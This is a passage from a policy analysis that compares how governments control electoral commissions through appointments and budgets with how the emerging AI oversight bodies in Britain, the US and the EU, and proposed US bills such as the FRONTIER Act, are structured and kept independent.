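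Within three months the panel had to fill two of the commission's three seats. One commissioner had retired in February 2024, and another unexpectedly resigned in March, weeks before a general election. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenges to the Appointment of Election Commissioners Act, 2023*, the court agreed on 13 March to hold a hearing two days later on an urgent request to stop the appointments. The president appointed Gyanesh Kumar and Sukhbir Singh Sandhu on 14 March. Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury, who represented the opposition on the panel, complained that he had received the shortlisted names ten minutes before the meeting. Kumar had worked in the home ministry under Amit Shah, the cabinet minister on the panel. In February 2025 a panel under the same law made Kumar chief commissioner.

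The legal challenge to the new panel has moved slowly. In September 2026, after hearings that began in May, two Supreme Court judges disagreed on whether a larger bench should decide the case. Prokerala's *CEC, ECs appointment law* (2026) reports both opinions. Justice Datta thought the 2023 ruling had already settled the main principle, that the executive must not have exclusive control over appointments. He accepted that Parliament did not have to keep the Chief Justice on the panel, but thought no minister could be expected to oppose the prime minister who had nominated him. Justice Satish Chandra Sharma thought it was a new constitutional question whether Parliament could leave out a neutral member. The Hitavada's *Five-judge SC bench to hear pleas on CEC, EC appointments* (2026) lists the hearing before five judges for 8 December 2026. By then the panel had appointed all three serving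 commissioners.

Meanwhile, the commission revised the electoral roll in the state of Bihar in June and July 2025 and demanded extensive documents as proof of citizenship. International IDEA (2025) reported that critics feared the haste and paperwork could disenfranchise millions of young people, migrants and members of marginalised groups. Kumar denied any wrongdoing. The commission extended the revision to other states, and by April 2026 it had removed millions of names in states about to vote, as Dawn's *India election roll overhaul sparks anger as key states vote* (2026) reports. Many of these people may have died, moved or registered twice, so the number of deletions alone does not show bias. A better test would compare wrongful deletions in areas that support the ruling party with those in areas that support its rivals.

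In September 2026 a newspaper reported that Sandhu and the third commissioner, Vivek Joshi, had formally objected at least 14 times in ten months to decisions that they said had bypassed them. The commission replied that written objections were part of its normal practice and that all three commissioners had approved the revision (The New Indian Express, *EC says reported internal objections were routine, rejects questions over its functioning*, 2026). If the report is accurate, it is evidence against simple government capture, because the same government-controlled panel had also chosen the two who objected. It also shows a weakness that appointment rules do not address. The law requires the commissioners to decide unanimously where possible and otherwise by majority (Waje, *EC reacts after report flags differences in poll panel on SIR*, 2026), but this rule has little effect if the chair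 issues orders without asking the others.

As in Thailand, strong protection from removal has made it hard for the opposition to act against Kumar, whom it distrusts. Parliament can dismiss a chief commissioner only as it would a Supreme Court judge, by a special majority in both houses. The government can dismiss the two other commissioners if the chief recommends it. In March 2026 Kumar was about to become the first chief commissioner to face a removal motion (Mittal and Surya, 2026, *Gyanesh Kumar*), but the motion could not succeed without votes from the governing coalition. In October the Supreme Court declined to suspend him but demanded answers to the claim that he took decisions alone (Mohanty, 2026, *SC refuses to suspend CEC Gyanesh Kumar*). Later that month it adjourned the case to give the petitioners time to reply (Jain, 2026, *'We Will Examine': Supreme Court Adjourns Pleas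 Alleging Unilateral ECI Decisions*).

The new law's defenders can point out that the old system gave the opposition no role. That system also produced T. N. Seshan, who enforced election rules strictly in the 1990s and greatly raised the commission's reputation. But it depended on each prime minister's restraint, and the opposition still does not trust the appointments, despite its formal role on the new panel. Adding a judge would not guarantee a neutral choice either, since Thailand's judges helped the old elite capture that country's commission. A judge is useful on a selection panel only if neither the government nor its rivals control the courts.

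### Hungary, Kenya and Albania

In Hungary, the two-thirds rule for electing the National Election Commission stopped protecting the opposition in 2010, when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Fidesz ended the sitting members' terms early and chose their replacements. A 2013 law set members' terms at nine years, longer than two parliamentary terms.

Fidesz probably gained more from redrawing the constituencies, friendly media and government advertising than from choosing the commission. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found the 2022 election well run but the competition unequal. In April 2026 Fidesz lost heavily to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, and Orbán conceded the same night. The commission Fidesz had chosen did not prevent this defeat, though a close result would have been a harder test. Tisza also won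 two-thirds of the seats, so it can fill the commission as freely as Fidesz did.

Kenya's problems began with an informal promise like the one that gave Mexico's left a place on its first council. In 1997 the parties agreed to share nominations to the electoral commission, but in 2007 President Mwai Kibaki appointed most of its members without consulting the opposition. When the commission declared him the winner that December, his rival Raila Odinga rejected the result, and more than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed. The commission's chair later said he did not know who had won the election.

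Kenya then replaced the commission and adopted a new constitution, but disputes continued. In 2017 the Supreme Court annulled the presidential election because of irregularities in how the commission had handled the results. In 2022 four of the seven commissioners disowned the result just as the chair announced it. President Uhuru Kenyatta, who backed the losing candidate, had appointed all four the year before. The court unanimously upheld the result, again settling a dispute that the commission could not. Kenya had no electoral commissioners from early 2023 to July 2025, so by-elections had to wait.

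In Albania the main parties nominated election officials at nearly every level, including the central commission, the district commissions and the teams that counted the votes, so each side could watch the other. The parties could also replace their nominees at short notice, which made officials depend on their parties and wasted much of the training the officials had received. In 2011 the first count for mayor of Tirana put the opposition candidate, Edi Rama, ten votes ahead. The ruling side's majority on the central commission then had officials count ballots that voters had put in the wrong boxes, and Rama lost.

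Two years later a small party left the governing coalition, and parliament dismissed the central commissioner that party had nominated. Three opposition nominees resigned in protest, leaving four members, too few to take decisions that needed five votes. A 2020 reform gave the central commission's daily management to a single official, but parties kept their role at lower levels.

Mexico's parties also shared out seats on the national council, but most of the people who ran its elections were career staff or ordinary citizens. The results were better than in Albania, where every count could become a negotiation between parties. Party members seem more useful on a board that supervises elections than in the offices and counting centres that run them.

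### Why people trust government-run elections in Sweden, Denmark and Norway

Desatova and Alexander describe the electoral bodies of Sweden, Denmark and Norway as highly independent in practice despite direct government control. In Sweden, a government agency coordinates elections, 290 municipalities run the polling stations and regional boards do the final count. In Denmark and Norway, a ministry and its officials handle the central tasks and municipalities run the voting.

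Scholars often credit a professional civil service for public trust in these elections. In these countries, appointment by merit took hold in the nineteenth century, before most adults could vote, so the first mass parties had little chance to fill the administration with supporters. Sweden's constitution also bars ministers and parliament from telling an agency how to apply the law in a particular case, so the Swedish agency has more functional independence than its place in the governmental model suggests. But Danish ministers can generally instruct their officials, and Danes trust their elections too, so Sweden's legal protection cannot be the whole explanation.

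Decentralisation makes interference harder as well. A minister who wanted to change a national result would need help from many municipalities, some of them run by rival parties. Councils also usually appoint people from several parties to the local committees that supervise voting, so each side has witnesses. Elections in the United States are even more decentralised, but Americans disagree sharply about whether to trust them. Many of the state and local officials in charge run for office as Democrats or Republicans.

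Openness gives the losers a way to check the result. Sweden has had a right of access to official documents since 1766, and officials count the ballots in public, then count them again. After the 2010 elections, a review board ordered new votes for the regional assembly in Västra Götaland and for part of the council in Örebro because of errors that could have affected the results. The board is separate from the officials who run elections, and its chair must have experience as a judge and cannot sit in parliament. Openness would not create trust if the documents revealed fraud.

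The last common explanation is an old habit of restraint: ministers do not try to influence the count because colleagues and voters would punish them. This is probably true but hard to test, because researchers usually infer the restraint from the lack of interference it is meant to explain. Proportional representation may help to sustain the restraint. It usually leaves no party with a majority, so a governing party that tampered with elections would risk losing the allies it needs to stay in office.

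All three countries have all of these features and are also rich, with little corruption, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters most. Their arrangements have not faced a government determined to abuse them. In Denmark, the newly elected parliament decides whether its members' elections were valid, a power that a ruthless majority could misuse. Denmark's high rating for actual independence shows that no majority has done so recently, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the rules would hold if one tried.

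### What case studies can add, and how they can mislead

A case study can show the order of events, which most statistical comparisons miss. International IDEA's classification would put all five Thai commissions under the independent model, but their selection and behaviour changed so much that an average for that model reveals little. Case studies can also expose flaws in the expert ratings. The Varieties of Democracy question combines autonomy from the government with impartiality. Under Yingluck, Thailand's commission was free of the government's control but worked against it, so an expert could reasonably give it a high score for autonomy or a low one for impartiality.

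The choice of cases can easily mislead, because scholars and journalists tend to write about scandals. Desatova and Alexander chose an election that was already notorious, so their study can show how capture happened but not how often. They note that more than 80 per cent of non-democratic regimes that hold elections have formally independent electoral bodies. Examples of captured commissions would therefore be easy to find even if the independent model made no difference to the risk. Comparing Thailand only with Sweden would suggest that countries should leave elections to ministries, while Costa Rica's trusted tribunal, or a ministry that runs elections for a dictator, would suggest the opposite.

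India may soon offer a more informative comparison within one country. If the Supreme Court restores a neutral member to the selection panel, researchers could compare the commissioners the new panel chooses with the three now in office, who work under the same constitution and have the same protection from dismissal.

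## Budgets and ministerial direction as means of control

Even when commissioners are protected from dismissal and their commission is independent by law, politicians can still limit what they do. A legislature can give a commission too little money, or a finance ministry can release the money too late to train polling staff. New staffing rules can abolish the posts of experienced officials or let a government ally choose their successors. Ministers can also publish a statement of priorities that the commission must take into account.

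Control through budgets or ministerial direction is harder to recognise than a dismissal. Most public bodies ask for more money than they get, so a cut that legislators make in revenge looks much like ordinary thrift. Even without a cut, commissioners may rule more cautiously if they expect an unwelcome ruling to reduce next year's budget, and outsiders will not see the reason for their caution. The best clues to the motive for a cut are its timing, the reasons legislators give for it, and whether they also reduce the commission's duties.

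### Who sets the budget and who checks the spending

According to the ACE Project, legislatures vote the electoral body's budget in 69 per cent of countries but scrutinise its spending in only 34 per cent. In Europe the figures are 84 and 54 per cent. The data are undated, so the percentages are only a rough guide to current practice.

The ACE Project counts a legislature's vote on an electoral commission's budget as a loss of autonomy, because the parties in the legislature compete in the elections. Many reformers count the same vote as a protection, because otherwise a finance minister might decide the budget alone. Where the governing party has a disciplined majority in parliament, there is little difference between a legislature's vote and a minister's decision.

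A legislature votes on a commission's budget before the election, so the vote can change how the commission runs it. An audit comes afterwards, so it can expose waste but cannot close polling stations, although a hostile legislature could still use repeated audits to intimidate officials. The ACE Project found that legislatures were somewhat less likely to control spending in more democratic countries, but who voted on the budget had no relation to the level of democracy. Klassen likewise found that budget rules made no measurable difference to whether voters thought elections were fair. Cross-national data therefore offer little support for financial autonomy as a general remedy. The evidence that politicians use money and instructions to control commissions comes from individual countries.

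### Britain's Speaker's Committee and the strategy statement

Britain's Electoral Commission answers to Parliament, not to a minister. Each year it sends an estimate of its costs to the Speaker's Committee, a ten-member body of the House of Commons. The committee takes advice from the Treasury and the national auditor, can change the estimate, and then puts it to the House. The committee also reviews the commission's five-year plan and oversees the appointment of commissioners.

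This arrangement stops the Treasury from setting the budget alone, but the government still has a part in the decision. Hawley and Parrett-Jung (2025) point out in *Democracy in danger*, a paper for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, that three of the ten members are ministers. The governing party held half the seats in 2025 and a majority in the parliamentary sessions of 2019–20 and 2020–21.

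The Elections Act 2022 gave ministers a more direct form of influence by letting them issue a "strategy and policy statement" that describes the government's priorities for elections and the commission's part in achieving them. The commission must "have regard" to the statement, so it must consider the priorities but may depart from them for a good reason. It must also report to the Speaker's Committee every year on what it has done about them. After strong opposition in the House of Lords, the government agreed that a statement could not refer to the investigation of a particular person and that Parliament would have to approve the text. The Conservative government published its draft in December 2023, and Parliament approved the statement early in 2024. One priority was to tackle voter fraud through identity checks at polling stations.

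Local Government Lawyer reported that Michael Gove, then the minister responsible, defended the power as a way to guide the commission where the law was not explicit and it had a "significant amount of discretion". Ministers also said that governments commonly set a policy framework for independent regulators, and that some MPs had lost confidence in the commission over its work on the Brexit referendum and the 2019 election. The think tank Policy Exchange later argued that only ministers, who answer to voters, can set the broad direction of a public body. But it found that few such bodies were subject to an explicit power of this kind, and accepted that some sensitive functions need distance from ministers.

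The commission objected that ministers from one party could shape how electoral law applied to themselves and their competitors. Vijay Rangarajan, its chief executive, said a government seeking re-election should not instruct "the people who are trying to referee that re-election". The objection had some force because the Conservatives had grievances against the commission, which had investigated their spending in the 2015 election. The commission also feared more lawsuits, because a party it had fined could claim that the commission had failed to consider the statement properly. Even the Speaker's Committee, which was supposed to use the statement to hold the commission to account, called it unnecessary.

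The objection in principle to this power is clearer than the damage it has done so far. Hawley and Parrett-Jung blame it for Britain's fall in the Varieties of Democracy ratings of electoral bodies' autonomy, from 3.74 out of 4 in 2020 to 3.12 in 2024. But Britain had already dropped from 15th place to 52nd by 2023, before ministers had issued any statement. Experts may have marked the country down for the new law itself, or for other changes such as the identity checks. Public trust in the commission to act as an independent regulator rose from 43 per cent in 2023 to 59 per cent in 2025, although the statement took effect in between. The critics' stronger argument is that a future government could use the power more aggressively. Ministers could steer an AI regulator in the same way by telling it to have regard to the growth of the national AI industry, without ordering it to approve a model.

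Labour opposed the power before it took office, but in July 2025 it decided to keep it and write its own statement. On 2 March 2026 the Communities Secretary, Steve Reed, promised to repeal the power in full (Wright, 2026, *Big win as government commits to restoring independence of Electoral Commission*). On 16 April a committee of MPs added the repeal to the Representation of the People Bill without a vote (debate record, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

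The Bill went to the Lords in September. Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, then gave notice that she would oppose the repeal clause, according to Unlock Democracy's *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*. By late November the government had tabled almost 300 amendments, and peers were still preparing to examine the Bill's rules on political finance, according to *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026). The power that the clause would repeal was still law in early December.

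Repealing the statement power would leave the Speaker's Committee as it is. Lord Evans, a former head of the security service MI5, has proposed an amendment to stop any party from dominating the committee (Jeffrey, 2026, *Why won't Labour give the Electoral Commission some teeth?*). The political scientist Alistair Clark, writing for Spotlight on Corruption, proposes adding three to five voting members from outside politics to the committee and requiring a two-thirds majority for any law affecting the commission's independence.

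Britain's experience suggests that a two-thirds rule would be a weak barrier to interference. Clark cites the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which required two-thirds of MPs to call an early election. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government repeatedly failed to get that many votes, so it called the election by passing a short Act, which needed only a simple majority. One British parliament cannot prevent the next from changing an ordinary law, so a two-thirds rule would mainly make interference more noticeable.

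### Mexico's cuts since 2018

Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE), which replaced the Federal Electoral Institute in 2014, has more formal protection than Britain's commission. The constitution makes it autonomous, and the president must forward its budget request to Congress unchanged. But the lower house alone approves federal spending. After Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who had rejected his 2006 election defeat, became president in 2018, his party, Morena, and its allies used their majority in that house to cut the institute's 2019 request by almost a billion pesos.

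A much larger cut, of about 4.9 billion pesos, came in the budget for 2022, the year López Obrador wanted a national vote on whether he should finish his term. The institute said it could not afford the vote and tried to postpone it, but the courts ordered it to go ahead. The institute opened about a third of the usual number of polling stations, and fewer than one voter in five took part. In June 2022, two months after the vote, the Supreme Court ruled that the deputies had not given adequate reasons for the cut.

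The government then turned to the institute's staff. In late 2022 López Obrador's allies failed to win the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, so they amended ordinary laws instead, in a package known as "Plan B". The package would have replaced most of the permanent officials in the 300 electoral districts, and the institute estimated that it would lose about 85 per cent of its career service. The government said the plan would save billions of pesos. Critics replied that the institute could not recruit and train polling staff across the country without those officials.

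The Supreme Court struck down the first part of Plan B in May 2023 and the rest in June, both times by nine votes to two, because Congress had rushed the bills through without proper debate. The judges therefore never decided whether such a large staff cut would violate the institute's autonomy, and a congressional majority that allowed proper debate could try again. A 2024 constitutional amendment has since replaced the court's judges with elected ones.

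The deputies cut the institute's request again for the first of these judicial elections, in June 2025, this time by about 13.5 billion pesos, a third of the total, and the institute opened roughly half as many polling stations as in the 2024 general election. Turnout was about 13 per cent, although an opposition boycott and long, unfamiliar ballots also kept people away. Both this election and the 2022 vote were projects of the governing party, and the cuts did not prevent either. They made voting less convenient and left the institute to take much of the blame. A defender of the cuts could answer that the institute ran both votes for far less than it had said it needed.

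The cuts continued after the institute changed leaders. Guadalupe Taddei became its president in 2023, after years of conflict between López Obrador and her predecessor, and the cut for 2025 came during her term. By late October 2026 she had left, amid press reports of a corruption network inside the institute. The lower house's budget committee proposed cutting 5 billion pesos from the institute's budget request for 2027, which Periódico Zócalo's *Avalan quitarle a INE 5 mmdp en PEF 2027 tras escándalo* described as a punishment. *Diputados proponen recortar 5 mil millones de pesos al INE para 2027* (Monsivais Preciado, 2026) reported that the money would go to schools, environmental protection, the search for missing people and civil aviation.

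The cut soon rose to 6 billion pesos, and some of the money went to childcare centres. Castellanos (2026) reports in *Tijeretazo al INE se profundiza* that the opposition National Action Party called this an electoral subsidy for the Labour Party, a Morena ally. Morena's leader in the house blocked a further cut of 500 million. Méndez and Camacho (2026) report in *Diputados descartan nuevos recortes al INE* that the institute kept 36.8 billion pesos for a year of federal elections. This was about 14 per cent less than it had requested. The institute's requests normally include the parties' public subsidies, which a constitutional formula protects, so it probably lost a larger share of its own operating budget.

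Legislators are also reconsidering who controls the institute's staff. A 2024 law let its president appoint senior officials without the council's approval. By October 2026, senators from Morena and the opposition had introduced four bills to revoke extraordinary powers at the institute (Robles de la Rosa 2026, *Senado busca quitar superpoderes en INE*).

President Claudia Sheinbaum, whose first proposal failed, said in November that she would try again to pass a wider reform after the 2027 elections (Grande, *Sheinbaum retomará reforma electoral después de las elecciones de 2027*, 2026). She wants to reduce public funding for parties and abolish the seats they fill from proportional lists (Diario de Yucatán, *Claudia Sheinbaum volverá a presentar propuesta de reforma electoral tras elecciones 2027*, 2026). Morena needs the Labour Party and the Greens for a two-thirds majority, and both depend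 heavily on those seats and subsidies, so their self-interest may protect the present rules better than the institute's constitutional status does.

### Remedies, and the case for public control

Countries can make budget pressure harder in several ways, each of which a determined majority can get round.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Direct submission of the request to the legislature | A minister trimming it before legislators see it | A governing majority can cut it, as in Mexico |
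| Funding for several years at a time | Punishment in the next annual budget | Inflation or new duties use up the money |
| A standing law that pays continuing costs, as in Canada | A crisis whenever legislators fail to agree on a budget | An ordinary majority can amend the law |
| A constitutional guarantee | A cut by an ordinary majority | A larger majority can amend the constitution |
| A duty to give reasons for a cut | Unexplained cuts | Courts may rule too late, as in 2022 |

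Multi-year funding is the most direct protection against legislators who would cut a body's budget in revenge for a ruling, because several budgets may pass before they can react. But a fixed sum loses value as prices rise. If they rise by 4 per cent a year, a budget of 100 in the first year buys only about 85 in the fifth. Electoral bodies can plan for most elections years ahead, but an AI regulator could not know how many models it would have to test or what each test would cost. It would need a way to ask for more money, and each request would give politicians a chance to bargain.

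Constitutional guarantees of funding vary in strength. Costa Rica's constitution bars the government's budget office from objecting to the electoral tribunal's planned spending on making the vote effective. This restrains only the executive, because the legislature still decides the budget. Mexico's constitution goes further for political parties by setting their subsidies with a formula, but the institute that audits them must request its own budget every year. A similar formula for the institute would end the annual dispute, but it could also fund waste or fail to cover an extra vote.

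The main objection to all these remedies is that public money needs public control. Commissioners are not elected, and a body that could set its own budget would have little reason to economise. López Obrador complained for years that the institute's councillors earned more than he did, and many Mexicans who supported fair elections could agree with him. The corruption allegations of 2026 strengthen the objection. The ACE Project acknowledges that two democratic principles conflict, since elected representatives should scrutinise every public body but should have no hold over the one that may decide their future. It also observes that many democracies have shown little concern for full financial autonomy. Danes trust their elections, which depend on ministry and municipal budgets.

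This reply is a good reason to audit a commission and make it justify its estimates in public, but a weaker reason to let a governing party change its budget shortly before an election, when the commission has little time to adjust. A legislature could set the total early, under a rule that lasts beyond one electoral term, and have an independent auditor check the accounts. An AI regulator could instead be funded by charging the companies it regulates, but it would then depend on industry rather than on politicians.

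## National AI oversight bodies that exist or have been proposed

Britain, the United States and the European Union all placed their main public AI bodies inside the executive, which corresponds to the governmental model of running elections. Politicians can therefore control these bodies more directly than they can an independent electoral commission, which they often have to influence through its budget or appointments. The main bill before the US Congress would also put a government department in charge, but private organisations would do much of the inspecting.

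### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which appoints its leaders and funds it. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties. Its researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

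The institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Developers give it access by agreement. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as the use of AI for weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The institute stayed within Kyle's department and gained no legal powers. Kyle could change its focus without a vote in Parliament, whereas ministers needed an Act and then Parliament's approval to give the Electoral Commission a statement of their priorities.

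### The US centre

The American counterpart also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) notes that NIST builds consensus on standards and does not regulate. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and told it to look for security threats in foreign models and to oppose foreign regulation he considered burdensome.

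By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

The centre depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), and it had already renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Soon afterwards, an executive order asked some companies to give the government 30 days to review their models before release (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill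 Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). These reviews are voluntary (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026), so a company can still decide for each release what the centre may see.

The centre's leaders have had little job security. In April 2026 it hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without giving a reason, as Collins (2026) reports in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The head of the parent institute has filled in since then.

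Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to please technology companies, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press report describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but it lacks the legal separation that defines an independent electoral commission.

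In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to establish it as the Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days (House Science Committee, 2026). The law would make the centre harder to abolish, but the Commerce Department would still run it.

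### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 as part of its technology department. The Commission appoints the office's head and pays for it from the EU budget. The office also promotes AI in Europe, so the same officials support the industry and supervise part of it.

The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers than the British and American bodies. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

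The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these do not show whether the model complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The EU's Court of Justice can review these decisions.

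The EU treaties forbid European commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the AI Office some independence from any one country's politics. But the office is legally part of the Commission, and the commissioners make its most important decisions. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, though the Commission chooses the panel and decides how to respond.

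### National authorities under the EU AI Act

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. They can demand documentation and, in some circumstances, source code, and can order an unsafe system off the market. Article 70 requires each country to choose at least one authority to supervise the market and at least one to approve the organisations that certify AI systems. Several countries missed the August 2025 deadline for doing so.

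The EU AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". It does not say who should appoint their leaders or when a government may dismiss them. Each country must give its authorities adequate money and staff, and report to the Commission on both every two years.

EU data protection law bars the heads of data protection authorities from taking instructions from anyone, and allows governments to dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The AI Act requires similar safeguards for the authorities that supervise certain sensitive uses of AI, including those in policing, border control and the courts, and in systems meant to influence elections.

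For other uses, a government can give the job to an agency under its own control. In 2025 Italy gave the main market supervision role to its national cybersecurity agency, whose director the prime minister appoints and can dismiss. Spain created a new AI agency and attached it to a ministry. A country could instead choose a well-protected existing regulator, so these authorities range from the governmental model to something close to the independent one.

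### The FRONTIER Act

The main American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and its cosponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

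| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the government |
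| Very large | Those that also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verification organisations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. Under that line, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, but there is no set term of office, required qualifications or protection from dismissal. Fees from developers would cover only the cost of the register, so Congress would have to fund the rest of the office's work.

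An independent verification organisation is a private auditor that checks developers against safety requirements under a government licence. To get a licence under the bill, it would have to submit its testing methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the organisation lost that independence, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The law would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct.

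The developer would choose its own verification organisation, and nothing in the bill stops it from switching later. The organisation would see unredacted records and report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable chance that the model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Verifiers could easily disagree about whether the benefits outweigh that risk.

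If a verifier reports on 1 March that a developer's safeguards are too weak, the developer has until 15 March to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report. The model can stay on the market throughout. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but none specifically for rejecting a verifier's advice. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

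Only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then issue an order after consulting the Under Secretary, whose agreement would not be required. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

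A developer could therefore release a new model without anyone's approval. Even the verification rules might not take effect if the Under Secretary's post were empty or its holder were slow, because the one-year deadline for developers to hire a verifier would start only when the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take clients.

### Trahan's revision and the rival bills

In November 2026 Trahan proposed a revision that would give the work to an office in the Commerce Department. The president would nominate the head of the office and the Senate would vote on confirmation, so the Commerce Secretary could no longer fill the post alone. Senators could reject a poor candidate, but they could also leave the post empty, as they did for months with seats on the FEC.

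Three other members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the bill would include compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and fines, and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The announcement does not name the official who would hold these powers. The sponsors were still asking experts and congressional committees for advice on the text.

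The two bills differ most clearly on state regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. In California, developers report incidents to the state's emergency services office, and New York's law creates an oversight office in its financial regulator. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, while Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. If a president left the federal office empty, strong state regulators could still act under the SAFE AI Act but would have much less power under the FRONTIER Act.

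Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act first and the developer would have to challenge the order. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

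States have also considered private verification. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot in Connecticut, where the consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not make it immune. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. The article objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk.

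### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body on 14 July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that US brokerage firms fund and must join. FINRA writes rules for the firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

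Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit their models to the AI version up to 30 days before release, and that it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become mandatory for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days after Hassabis published the idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

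The proposal does not specify whether the body would have a guaranteed right to see models. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board, but critics worry that those members may develop industry ties.

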